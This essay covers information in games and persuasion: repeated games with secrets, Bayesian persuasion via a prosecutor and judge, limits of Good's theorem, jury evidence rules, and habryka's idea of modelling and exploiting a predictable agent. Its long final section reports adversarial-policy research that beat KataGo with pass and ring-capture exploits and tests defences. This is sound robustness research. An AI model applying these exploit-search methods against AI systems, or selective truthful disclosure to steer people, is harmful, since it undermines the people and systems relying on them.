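A signal meant for one opponent may reach another. In an example from *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023), the United States might want to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia but show it to Iran. The paper models one informed player who plays separate games against two opponents at the same time, with everyone seeing all the moves.

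Suppose she plays the silence game against one opponent and the hint game against the other, and the same secret decides the version of both. The games are worth 1/4 and 1 a round when played separately. But the hint that earns her 1 in the hint game also moves the other opponent's belief to 3/4 or 1/4, where the silence game is worth 3/16. She can guarantee a total of 1 + 3/16 a round, which is 1/16 less than if each opponent saw only their own game.

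She may be able to recover the loss if the opponents cooperate. Pahl shows that the full sum is an equilibrium payoff under certain conditions, which these two games meet. The players follow a fixed sequence of moves that carries no information, and they punish anyone who departs from it. In the hint game, for example, she and her opponent could play Top–Left, Top–Middle, Top–Right and Bottom–Right for a quarter of the rounds each, which pays her an average of 1 in either version without giving any hint. He accepts this because she could force him to pay as much anyway. But this is only one of many equilibria, and an opponent who refuses to cooperate can still hold her to the lower figure. Pahl also found pairs of games in which no equilibrium reaches the full sum.

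When both players hold secrets, each would like the other to reveal first. Either player can go a long time without using their own information, learn nearly everything the other's strategy gives away, and only then begin to use what they know. Jean-François Mertens and Zamir built a game in which the first player can guarantee herself only −1/4 a round, while the second can hold her only to 0, so the game has no long-run value. This happens because each player must choose one strategy that works for every long game. If both players know the number of rounds, the game does have a value, and Mertens and Zamir proved that this value converges as the number of rounds grows.

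### When interests partly agree

All of this assumes a zero-sum game. When the players' interests overlap, a leak can help both. In one of Tomala's examples, an informed sender sends one message to a receiver, who then picks one of five actions. If the receiver learns nothing, he acts cautiously, and the sender gets 0 while he gets 5. If he learns everything, she gets 1 and he gets 10. If the message moves his belief from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4, she gets 3 and he gets 6. Both then do better than if he had learned nothing, though he would prefer to know more. The sender also has no reason to send the wrong message, because she gets 3 from either one.

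When repeated, such games usually have many equilibria rather than a single value, and the players don't always need partial secrecy to reach them. Renault cites a theorem by Jonathan Shalev showing that if the uninformed player's own payoffs don't depend on the secret, the two can reach any of their equilibrium payoffs in an equilibrium where the informed player eventually reveals everything. If a sender can commit in advance to the odds of sending each message, the same concave curve gives the most she can gain. This result is the basis of what economists call Bayesian persuasion.

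## Steering a decision with true statements

Bayesian persuasion is the study of how one person can change another's decision without lying, by choosing what the other finds out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, introduce it with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

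### The prosecutor's best investigation

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can get twice as many convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, or one half. Both verdicts now look equally good to her, and the model assumes that she convicts in such a case. (If she needed a little more persuading, the prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people at almost no cost to himself.)

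| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 70 |
| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 100 |

The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. That makes 70 correct decisions, as many as if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. So the prosecutor has steered her from no convictions to 60, and by her own standard she is no worse off. The prosecutor gains at the expense of the 30 innocent people the judge convicts, who are much worse off.

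Aumann and Maschler's concave curve, which gives the value of a secret in repeated games, also gives the prosecutor's best expected payoff. His payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief in guilt reaches one half, so the curve rises in a straight line up to that point. At a prior of 0.3, his best expected payoff is therefore 0.6. If the prior were one half or more, the judge would convict by default, and he would do best not to investigate.

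When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, and when she convicts, she is only barely persuaded of guilt. If she acquitted any guilty defendants, the prosecutor could get more convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminated them too. If incriminating results left her more than barely persuaded, he could choose one that incriminated more of the innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for a wide class of problems.

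The judge can also protect herself without ignoring any information. Suppose she commits to convicting only when she is at least 90 per cent sure. The prosecutor can then incriminate only about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants, so the judge convicts about 33 people and decides about 97 of the 100 cases correctly. This standard is stricter than her own preferences call for, but she gains from it because the prosecutor has to design a better investigation to meet it.

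The prosecutor's power depends on controlling what comes to light. He must report an unexpected witness, even one who spoils his design, and he must be unable to hide a result once he has it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept randomised trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling anyone. In other settings the persuader can keep quiet or lie, but this doesn't help him against a receiver who reasons correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other rules of communication, including ones that allow unverifiable advice, would let him gain more than he does in their model.

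### Good's theorem

The judge could not have got fewer than 70 verdicts right. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a lone decision-maker never does worse on average by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Let *a* stand for an action, *u*(*a*) for its utility, and *e* for a possible result of an observation you could make before choosing. If you choose without looking, the highest utility you can expect is maxₐ E[*u*(*a*)]. If you look first, you can expect Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *e*]. If you looked but still took the action that seemed best beforehand, whatever you saw, your expected utility would be the same as without looking, because the expectations after each result average out to the original one. Choosing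 the best action for each result can only match or improve on that. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's earlier statement of the point: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

The gain is zero only if one action is a best choice whatever the result. For the judge, acquittal is such an action, since it is best after a clean result and ties with conviction after an incriminating one. Her expected accuracy is 0.7 without the investigation and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 with it. The investigation the prosecutor chose therefore doesn't make her decisions more accurate, although it benefits him a lot.

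The theorem holds only if collecting and using the evidence takes no money, time or anything else you value. You must also choose whatever maximises your expected utility, update your beliefs by Bayes's rule, and keep the same preferences throughout. Looking at the evidence must not change the facts that your payoff depends on, including what other people do. You calculate the expectation from your own probabilities, so if these are badly wrong, looking can still leave you worse off on average.

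### A cautious player and a truthful opponent

Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a game in which player A moves left or right and player B then picks one of two outcomes. A knows the payoffs but can't reliably predict B's choice, so A uses maximin, taking the branch with the better guaranteed payoff, rather than maximising expected utility.

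| A's move | Outcome B would choose | Other outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | A gets 2, B gets 3 | A gets 0 |
| Right | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 1 |

Left guarantees A nothing and right guarantees 1. A therefore goes right, and B picks the outcome that pays A 3 and B 2.

Suppose that before A moves, B truthfully tells A which outcome it will choose if A goes left. A can then rule out the payoff of 0, so going left guarantees A 2, while going right guarantees only 1. A goes left and gets 2, while B gets 3. The disclosure raises A's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2.

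B disclosed only what it would have done anyway, but A lost because it learned about one branch and not the other. A could have avoided the loss by refusing to listen. It could also have asked what B would do on the right, because a truthful answer would have raised the guaranteed payoff there to 3. Someone who compares two leases by their worst possible cost could make the same mistake if the agent for one of them truthfully states a cap on repair costs.

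The paper's main theorem is that B can bring about any "inducible" outcome with at most *n* truthful disclosures in a game where A and B take turns, each making *n* decisions between two options. An outcome is inducible if, once B has disclosed its own moves on the path to it, A is guaranteed a strictly better result at each of its turns by staying on the path than by leaving it. B therefore discloses those moves, of which there are at most *n*, and A follows the path. Such a game has 4ⁿ outcomes, so when each player makes ten decisions there are more than a million, and B needs at most ten disclosures to bring about any inducible one.

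Most of the difficulty lies in that definition, which can exclude many outcomes. In an example where A and B each make two decisions, A's 16 possible payoffs run in order from 0 to 15 across the tree. Before any disclosure, the left half guarantees A 2 and the right half guarantees 10. B can induce only the outcomes that give A 10, 11, 14 or 15. No truthful disclosure can make A choose the left half, because the highest payoff there is 7. B can't induce the outcomes that give A 8, 9, 12 or 13 because A would choose the other branch at its second decision.

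A true disclosure removes possibilities, so it can't lower the payoff a maximin player can guarantee. B therefore can't push A's actual payoff below what A could have guaranteed at the start. B can only reduce what A would have received above that guarantee. In the small game, A would have received 2 points above it, and B took away 1.

The paper is less clear about B's incentives. In a variant of the small game, B prefers the left-hand outcome that gives A nothing, so disclosing this preference doesn't attract A. Artemov and Prud'homme conclude that neither left-hand outcome is inducible. But their formal definition ignores B's payoffs, so under it B could still induce the outcome that gives A a payoff of 2 by committing to it. The theorem therefore describes what B could bring about if it were willing to make any commitment. B must also find the path it likes best, and the number of paths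 to check grows exponentially with the length of the game.

An outsider can steer a game in a similar way. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir had already used the term "inducible set" in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, which models a "maven", an agent who has information the players want but takes no part in the game. Their set contains every outcome that the maven can make the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information.

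The practical importance of the two-player result depends on how many people reason like A. If A had assumed that B would do what was best for B, A would have expected 3 on the right and 2 on the left, and the disclosure would have changed nothing. Artemov and Prud'homme suggest that the mechanism may work against other decision rules, but they prove it only for maximin.

### When ignoring information pays

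Blinding can help when one of the conditions of Good's theorem fails, most obviously when the receiver misjudges the source. Suppose the judge believes that the investigation incriminates three in seven innocent defendants, but it really incriminates five in seven. She then convicts 80 defendants in 100, and only 50 of her 100 verdicts are correct. If she treats any incriminating result as proof, the prosecutor can incriminate everyone, and only 30 of her verdicts are correct. If she ignored him and acquitted everyone, 70 would be correct.

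She would also lose a great deal by ignoring an honest prosecutor, whose investigation would let her decide correctly every time. Suppose he either always finds the truth or incriminates everyone, and she can't tell which. She does better by following him than by ignoring him if she thinks the probability that he is honest is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. So the case for blinding is weaker than the size of the possible deception suggests, unless she has no sound way to estimate that probability.

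Her decision rule may also be the weak point. Good's theorem assumes that you can put a single probability on each event, but people often can't. Wheeler would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, and would sell it for no less than 90. A true and apparently harmless statement can harm someone with beliefs like these.

Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin out of your sight and offers you a bet that wins £3 on heads and loses £2 on tails. The bet is worth 50p to you on average. A playing card lies face down on the table, and you have no idea how likely it is to be red. Before you decide, they truthfully tell you that either the coin shows heads and the card is red, or the coin shows tails and the card is black. If the probability of red was *r*, the probability of heads is now *r* too, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. If you judge a bet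 by the worst probability you can't rule out, you will refuse the bet.

You would also refuse if you learned that the coin and the card didn't match. You can see in advance that either message will make you refuse a good bet, so it would be worth paying up to 50p not to hear it. This widening of a probability after new evidence is called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* shows how ignoring information avoids dilation, and argues that ignoring even relevant information can sometimes be better. *Can free evidence be bad?* proves that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules, though the result depends on how people approach a sequence of decisions. In the coin example, you could listen safely if you could commit beforehand to taking the bet whatever you heard.

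Even someone with precise and accurate beliefs can lose by becoming informed if other people react to the fact that they are informed. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players face one of two equally likely states. One player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The table shows one version of the game, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

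| | State 1, Left | State 1, Middle | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Middle | State 2, Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, Left is her best choice whatever he does. Against Bottom, for instance, Left gives her 2, while Middle and Right each give her 1.5 on average. He can work this out, so he plays Bottom, and both get 2.

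If she learns the state and he knows that she has, he expects her to play Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2. Bottom would then give him nothing, so he plays Top and gets 1. She gets 0.3 instead of 2. In *Solution Set 13*, a set of worked answers on game theory, he knows the state from the start, and she loses just as much by learning it.

She loses only because he knows she is informed. If she learned the state secretly, he would still play Bottom and she would get 3. To benefit from staying uninformed, she has to convince him that she hasn't learned the state. An opponent who wanted to hurt both of them could announce the state in front of them.

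Ignorance could also help sellers in the market for lemons. Wheeler points out that trade could recover if dealers knew as little about their cars as buyers did.

### Keeping evidence from juries

*Paranoia* offers the limits on what American jurors may see as an example of blinding, and they allow a look at the drawbacks of blinding in a real institution. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. Rule 404 bars lawyers from using a person's character to show that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion, so prosecutors generally can't use earlier convictions to suggest that a defendant has offended again.

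The usual defence of rules that exclude evidence is that jurors give some kinds of it too much weight. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, argue that exclusion can help even a perfectly rational jury. They describe a man on trial for robbing a shop at 10 p.m. who has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. Taken by itself, the video makes his guilt less likely. But if jurors think a guilty man is much more likely than an innocent one to show such an alibi, seeing the video may make them more suspicious.

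An innocent defendant who fears that reaction may withhold the video, while a guilty one who expects it to impress the jury shows it. If the jurors think that only innocent defendants show such videos, they become more confident of innocence when they should become less confident. Everyone has reasoned correctly from a belief about what the others would do, but the beliefs don't match. Bull and Watson conclude that a court should consider excluding evidence when what the jury might infer from the decision to disclose it could outweigh what the evidence shows by itself. In some cases, the court should admit two documents only as a pair.

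Bull and Watson illustrate this with a lawsuit by a woman named Robitaille, who fell on a carpeted staircase in a theatre. The trial court let the jury hear that two girls had fallen there a few weeks earlier, when the carpet was loose. An appeal court ruled that the jury should not have heard this, because nobody had shown that the carpet was still loose when Robitaille fell. In Bull and Watson's simplified version of the case, the earlier accident can mislead a rational jury only if the injured person's own impression of the carpet is a strong clue. In the least extreme case, a loose carpet has to give the same impression 33 times in 36. So the model gives a reason to exclude the evidence, but in this example only under rather special conditions.

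Their standard is also cautious. They rate each rule by the worst result that could follow when everyone is rational, which is a form of maximin. If the jury and the defendant do understand each other, excluding the video just deprives the jury of useful evidence.

Laudan and Allen (2011), in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths*, object to hiding earlier convictions. They write that in most of the developed world, the people who decide a case routinely learn of the defendant's record. They draw on a study of 358 criminal jury trials in and around four American cities. Juries acquitted 23.9 per cent of defendants whose records stayed hidden and 20.3 per cent of those whose records came out. Among defendants who didn't testify, conviction rates were 71.4 per cent with a hidden record and 72.7 per cent with a known one. Among those who testified, the rates were 76.6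 and 77.8 per cent.

Yet juries acquitted defendants with no record almost twice as often as those with one, whether or not the jurors knew about the record. Laudan and Allen call excluding records "self-defeating" and suspect that it may even contribute to the conviction of innocent people. This could happen if jurors who know that courts hide records suspect that any defendant who stays silent has one, including defendants who don't. But the figures would look much the same if prosecutors had stronger evidence against people with records.

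The comparison includes only 74 trials in which juries learned of the record. They acquitted in 15, so the true acquittal rate in such trials could easily be nine points higher or lower. Judges also don't admit records at random, and may admit them where they matter least. The average may also hide a larger effect in close cases. *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense* (Colb, 2009) reports a finding by Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans that a revealed record can significantly raise the odds of a guilty verdict when the rest of the evidence is marginal. Innocent defendants most need protection in those trials, so the small average difference isn't a good enough reason to drop the rule.

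A court can also admit evidence but tell the jury to use it only for certain purposes. Under the advisory committee's notes on Rule 403, reprinted in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), judges should consider how well such an instruction would work before they exclude evidence. Many judges have doubted that these instructions work at all. Laudan and Allen quote Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, who thought that putting a defendant's earlier crimes out of mind was beyond not only jurors' powers but "anybody's else".

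Exclusion avoids that difficulty because the judge looks at the evidence and keeps it from the jury. A judge who tries a case alone has nobody to do this for them. Bull and Watson note that one federal appeals court called excluding evidence for unfair prejudice in such trials "a useless procedure", since the judge must look at the evidence to decide whether to ignore it.

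## An opponent who can predict you: diagonalization and the Go program KataGo

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could plan his investigation because he knew which results would make the judge convict. habryka's *Diagonalization* considers the extreme case of an opponent who can easily predict everything you will do, including how you will react to his attempts to predict you. To him you are part of the surroundings, like a vending machine. He works out how you would respond to each thing he might do, then does whatever is best for him. If there are too many possibilities to check them all, he can start with one and keep adjusting it in whatever direction improves the result.

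habryka calls this "diagonalizing" against someone. No real opponent can do it perfectly, but one who wants to come close has to take three steps. He gathers information about how you work, so that he can build a model of you. He runs the model to see what you would do in various situations. Then he searches for inputs, meaning things he can do or show you, that reliably produce the behaviour he wants.

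Your partner in the bicycle shops could do all this in his head. After watching you judge twenty streets, he knows that you worry more about parking than rent. He predicts that you would still bid if he told you the rent near the station will rise, but would drop the site if he told you the council will remove the parking bays, so he tells you about the parking bays.

habryka matches each of the three defences from the first post to one of these steps. Purging hinders the first, because an opponent you have removed finds it harder to study you. (The post labels this step 2, but the description fits step 1.) Unpredictability hinders the second, because he has to run his model many more times to learn how you are likely to behave. Blinding hinders the third. If you ignore the inputs he controls most easily, he must search harder for one that works.

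Such an opponent uses two channels in turn, first learning how you decide and then influencing what you decide. Privacy therefore has to cover your habits as well as your plans. If your partner knows that you always bid a tenth of a shop's expected takings, he can work out the £40,000 figure without finding it in a shared folder.

The model leaves out a lot, as habryka admits. It contains only two agents, so you can't hire an auditor. It also assumes that actions use up no resources. And it covers how to limit the damage an opponent does, but not how to do well once you have shut him out.

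### When both players predict

Suppose Anna and Ben play rock-paper-scissors. Each predicts the other perfectly and plays whatever beats the predicted move. If Anna predicts rock, she plays paper. But Ben has predicted paper, so he plays scissors, and Anna's prediction is wrong. The same thing happens whichever move she predicts, so they can't both predict perfectly and act on their predictions.

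habryka limits this argument to zero-sum games without a Nash equilibrium. Strictly speaking, rock-paper-scissors has one, in which both players choose at random. What it lacks is an equilibrium in fixed moves. In a zero-sum game that has one, two perfect predictors can settle there.

Anna can protect herself by playing each move with probability 1/3. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, she then averages 0 whatever Ben plays. As in the till game, knowing the probabilities doesn't help him, and he gains only if he sees which move she has picked before he chooses his own.

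If Ben always knows her move in time, she averages −1 a round. Suppose instead that he only gets a glimpse and guesses her move correctly with probability *q*, with his mistakes split evenly between the other two moves. He wins with probability *q*, loses with probability (1 − *q*)/2 and otherwise draws, so she loses an average of (3*q* − 1)/2 a round. Her average loss is 0 at *q* = 1/3, when he is guessing at random, and 1/4 at *q* = 1/2.

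The even mix also fails to exploit weak opponents. If Ben always played rock, Anna could win every round with paper, but her average score with the even mix would still be 0.

### Predictors, quines and "bigger" agents

The original version of *Diagonalization* claimed more than the argument about Anna and Ben supports. It held that if one agent can predict another, the second can't predict the first, because the attempt would start an infinite regress and require solving the halting problem. That would take a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and mathematicians have proved that no such program can exist.

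A commenter replied that mutual prediction fails only if one agent acts against the other's prediction. The halting problem has no solution because someone can always write a program that works out what the predictor will say about it and then does the opposite. But one can often prove that a particular program stops. habryka agreed and replaced the argument with the one about rock-paper-scissors.

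As an example of prediction without regress, the commenter described a Python program that prints a Java program, which in turn prints the original Python program. Each contains a full description of the other, and neither is "bigger". More generally, the commenter doubted that agents can be usefully ordered by size. An agent can even diagonalize against itself, by making its own next action unpredictable to itself. habryka accepted this too, and said that the talk of bigger and smaller agents was only a way to picture the strict case.

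Prediction can also help the person predicted. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it predicts that you will take that box and leave a smaller sure prize behind. The commenter mentioned a version in which the predictor is weaker than you and you could easily simulate it. You still want to be predictable, because the box will be empty if the predictor can't predict what you will do. In a simpler case, two people who want to meet but can't phone each other both benefit from being predictable.

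The word "diagonalization" comes from a proof by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Given any list of decimals, he could construct a decimal missing from the list by making its first digit differ from the first number's first digit, its second digit from the second number's second digit, and so on. In the strict sense, then, an agent diagonalizes by escaping a prediction. habryka uses the word more loosely for simulating others to exploit them, and considered replacing it with "leveling", a term from poker.

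The same commenter proposed a milder alternative to blinding. You can reason about a powerful agent without watching what it does, or watch it but keep what you see from influencing your other decisions. For the station site, you could write down your own estimate of the trade before asking your partner, then use his answer only to decide which hours to check with the clicker.

### Randomising, acting erratically and doing less

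The commenter who counted five strategies split randomness into maximin randomisation, which Anna used, and erraticness, which means doing something the opponent doesn't expect.

Maximin randomisation protected Anna from an opponent who knew her method, but it requires knowing the game well enough to calculate the odds. A maximin player choosing under uncertainty can also still fall for a selective true disclosure. Erratic behaviour requires less calculation and can succeed against someone who knows you only partly. Against a full predictor it does more harm than good, because he has predicted it too and may have set things up to provoke it.

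The commenter suggested that someone in that position limit their repertoire by doing nothing where possible, sticking to protocol and avoiding unfamiliar situations. A hacker looks for a state that a system's designers never considered, and a con artist tries to get a clerk to break procedure.

To see why this might help, let *R* be the set of actions you are capable of, and let *u*(*a*) be the value to you of action *a*. If the opponent can find an input that triggers any action they choose from *R*, you will get the lowest *u*(*a*). Adding an action to *R* can lower that minimum but never raise it. So a shop assistant who can only pay listed suppliers at listed prices is hard to exploit, however well the opponent understands the assistant, but the shop will miss some bargains from unlisted suppliers.

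This reasoning assumes that each action has roughly the same value whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, an action's value depends on the opponent's move, so a player who only plays rock loses every round to anyone who notices. A small repertoire is suitable when you have at least one action that is safe against everything the opponent can do.

### How researchers beat KataGo

Researchers were able to try something close to habryka's three steps on a very strong Go program, KataGo. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and its neural network suggests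 moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could make only legal moves. They had what the paper calls gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output but could not read the numbers inside it. An attacker used that output to predict KataGo's replies when planning a move. It improved by repeatedly playing frozen copies of KataGo, first weak versions and then stronger ones.

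The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

The researchers blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule made KataGo only slightly weaker. When neither version used search, the restricted one won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one.

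A new attacker trained against the restricted program found a different weakness. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The table shows how often this cyclic attack beat the unrestricted KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
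| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour a move on a good home computer. The last two figures could easily be off by ten points because they come from only 50 games. Even so, more search clearly helped, but it did not solve the problem. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

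Training the cyclic attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker beat KataGo, which beats every human in ordinary play, but the attacker lost even to amateurs. This circle doesn't fit habryka's picture of a strong agent containing a weak one. It agrees better with the commenter's view that agents have no general order of size.

The attacker didn't need perfect predictions. It planned its moves on the false assumption that KataGo would reply without searching. Wang and colleagues built another version that simulated KataGo's search in full, which raised the win rate of the passing attack from 15 to 88 per cent against a KataGo with 8 visits. Full simulation made no difference to the finished cyclic attack at any level they tested, up to 128 visits. An accurate model seems to matter less once the attacker has found a mistake that the victim makes in many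 circumstances.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should never beat either program.

People did much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits a move, and other players later used the same idea against several more programs.

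This weakens secrecy as a defence. Even if the owner of a closed program refuses all access to it, an attacker can practise on an open program with the same weakness and then use the general idea against the closed one. Secrecy would have helped more against the trained attacker, which had specialised in KataGo, than against a person who understood why the trick worked.

### How the defences fared

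In December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. Only 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from these positions, but by May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

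A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on hand-picked positions. A new cyclic attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training, and the researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

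They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a position where it needs to take one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even received a signal marking the forbidden moves. The attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

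The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the attacker from the last round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained without the intermediate versions and with less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defended program, won 81 per cent at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the arms race gave some protection.

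The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's was convolutional, meaning each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits. An attacker retrained to beat it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, and even the original attacker, which had not been trained against such a network, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

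| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against a newly trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-picked positions | Original attack stops working | Loses 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine-round arms race | Loses a few per cent | Loses 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | Loses 2.5% at 512 visits | Loses 78% at 65,536 visits |

All three defences would have seemed to work if they had been tested only against old attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. They therefore hoped that a faster way to generate many different attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They also suggested letting the defender keep learning while the attacker probes it, which none of their experiments did.

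### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring and had the original cyclic attacker play on. The attacker won 70 per cent of the time against an ordinary convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. But they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and newly trained attackers beat every defence in the earlier experiments.

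In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still considered the underlying problem unsolved. According to Wu, networks learn rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups and fail for rings. One such rule decides whether an enclosed empty point protects a group by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the enemy holds. Training on more rings corrects the common cases, but rings can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them and in the fights nearby, which creates more combinations than anyone can list.

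According to KataGo's training site, its first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and its public training run began switching to this architecture in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that the change alone won't fix the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer might.

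### From Go programs to people and institutions

The experiments strongly support one part of habryka's argument, that a player can be excellent on average and still lose reliably to an opponent who has found the right inputs. KataGo's ordinary results did not reveal this vulnerability. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

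KataGo was vulnerable because it made mistakes, and being predictable only made them easier to find. Go differs from rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed move loses to an opponent who predicts it. Go players see the whole board and take turns, so some fixed strategy does at least as well as any random mix of strategies, even if the opponent knows it in advance. No one can calculate that strategy, but an opponent would gain little by predicting a program that came close enough to it. Erratic moves would probably just have made KataGo weaker.

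We learn less from the experiments about the other defences. A Go player can't ignore the opponent's moves, so nobody could test blinding. KataGo also couldn't refuse to play or ask a third party about a suspicious position, and it couldn't change its habits after a loss because the researchers attacked frozen copies. People can do all of these things, and few adversaries can practise thousands of times on an exact copy of their victim.

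An institution with published rules may be closer to KataGo's situation. A tax adviser can try one scheme after another on paper against a tax code that stays the same until a legislature amends it. But officials can still reject a scheme that follows the letter of the rules, and no experiment on Go programs measures how much that discretion protects the institution.

Wu thinks that people learn differently than networks do, and can usually grasp the trick with rings after seeing a few examples. That is a reason to expect people to recover from an exploit faster than KataGo did. But he was describing players who have had the trick explained to them, and an adversary who finds a person's weakness has good reason not to explain it.

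## A biased adviser: listen, ignore or hand over the decision

KataGo had to respond to every move its opponent made, but you can listen to a biased adviser, ignore him or let him decide. Economists have studied all three responses in one small model, so we can directly compare the damage done through influence with the damage done through delegated control.

Suppose you have to decide how much to spend on fitting out a new shop. The right amount is somewhere between nothing and £100,000, and every figure in that range seems equally likely to you. Your partner knows the right amount. He wants the shop to do well, but he also owns part of the firm that does the fitting, so he always wants to spend £10,000 more than the right amount.

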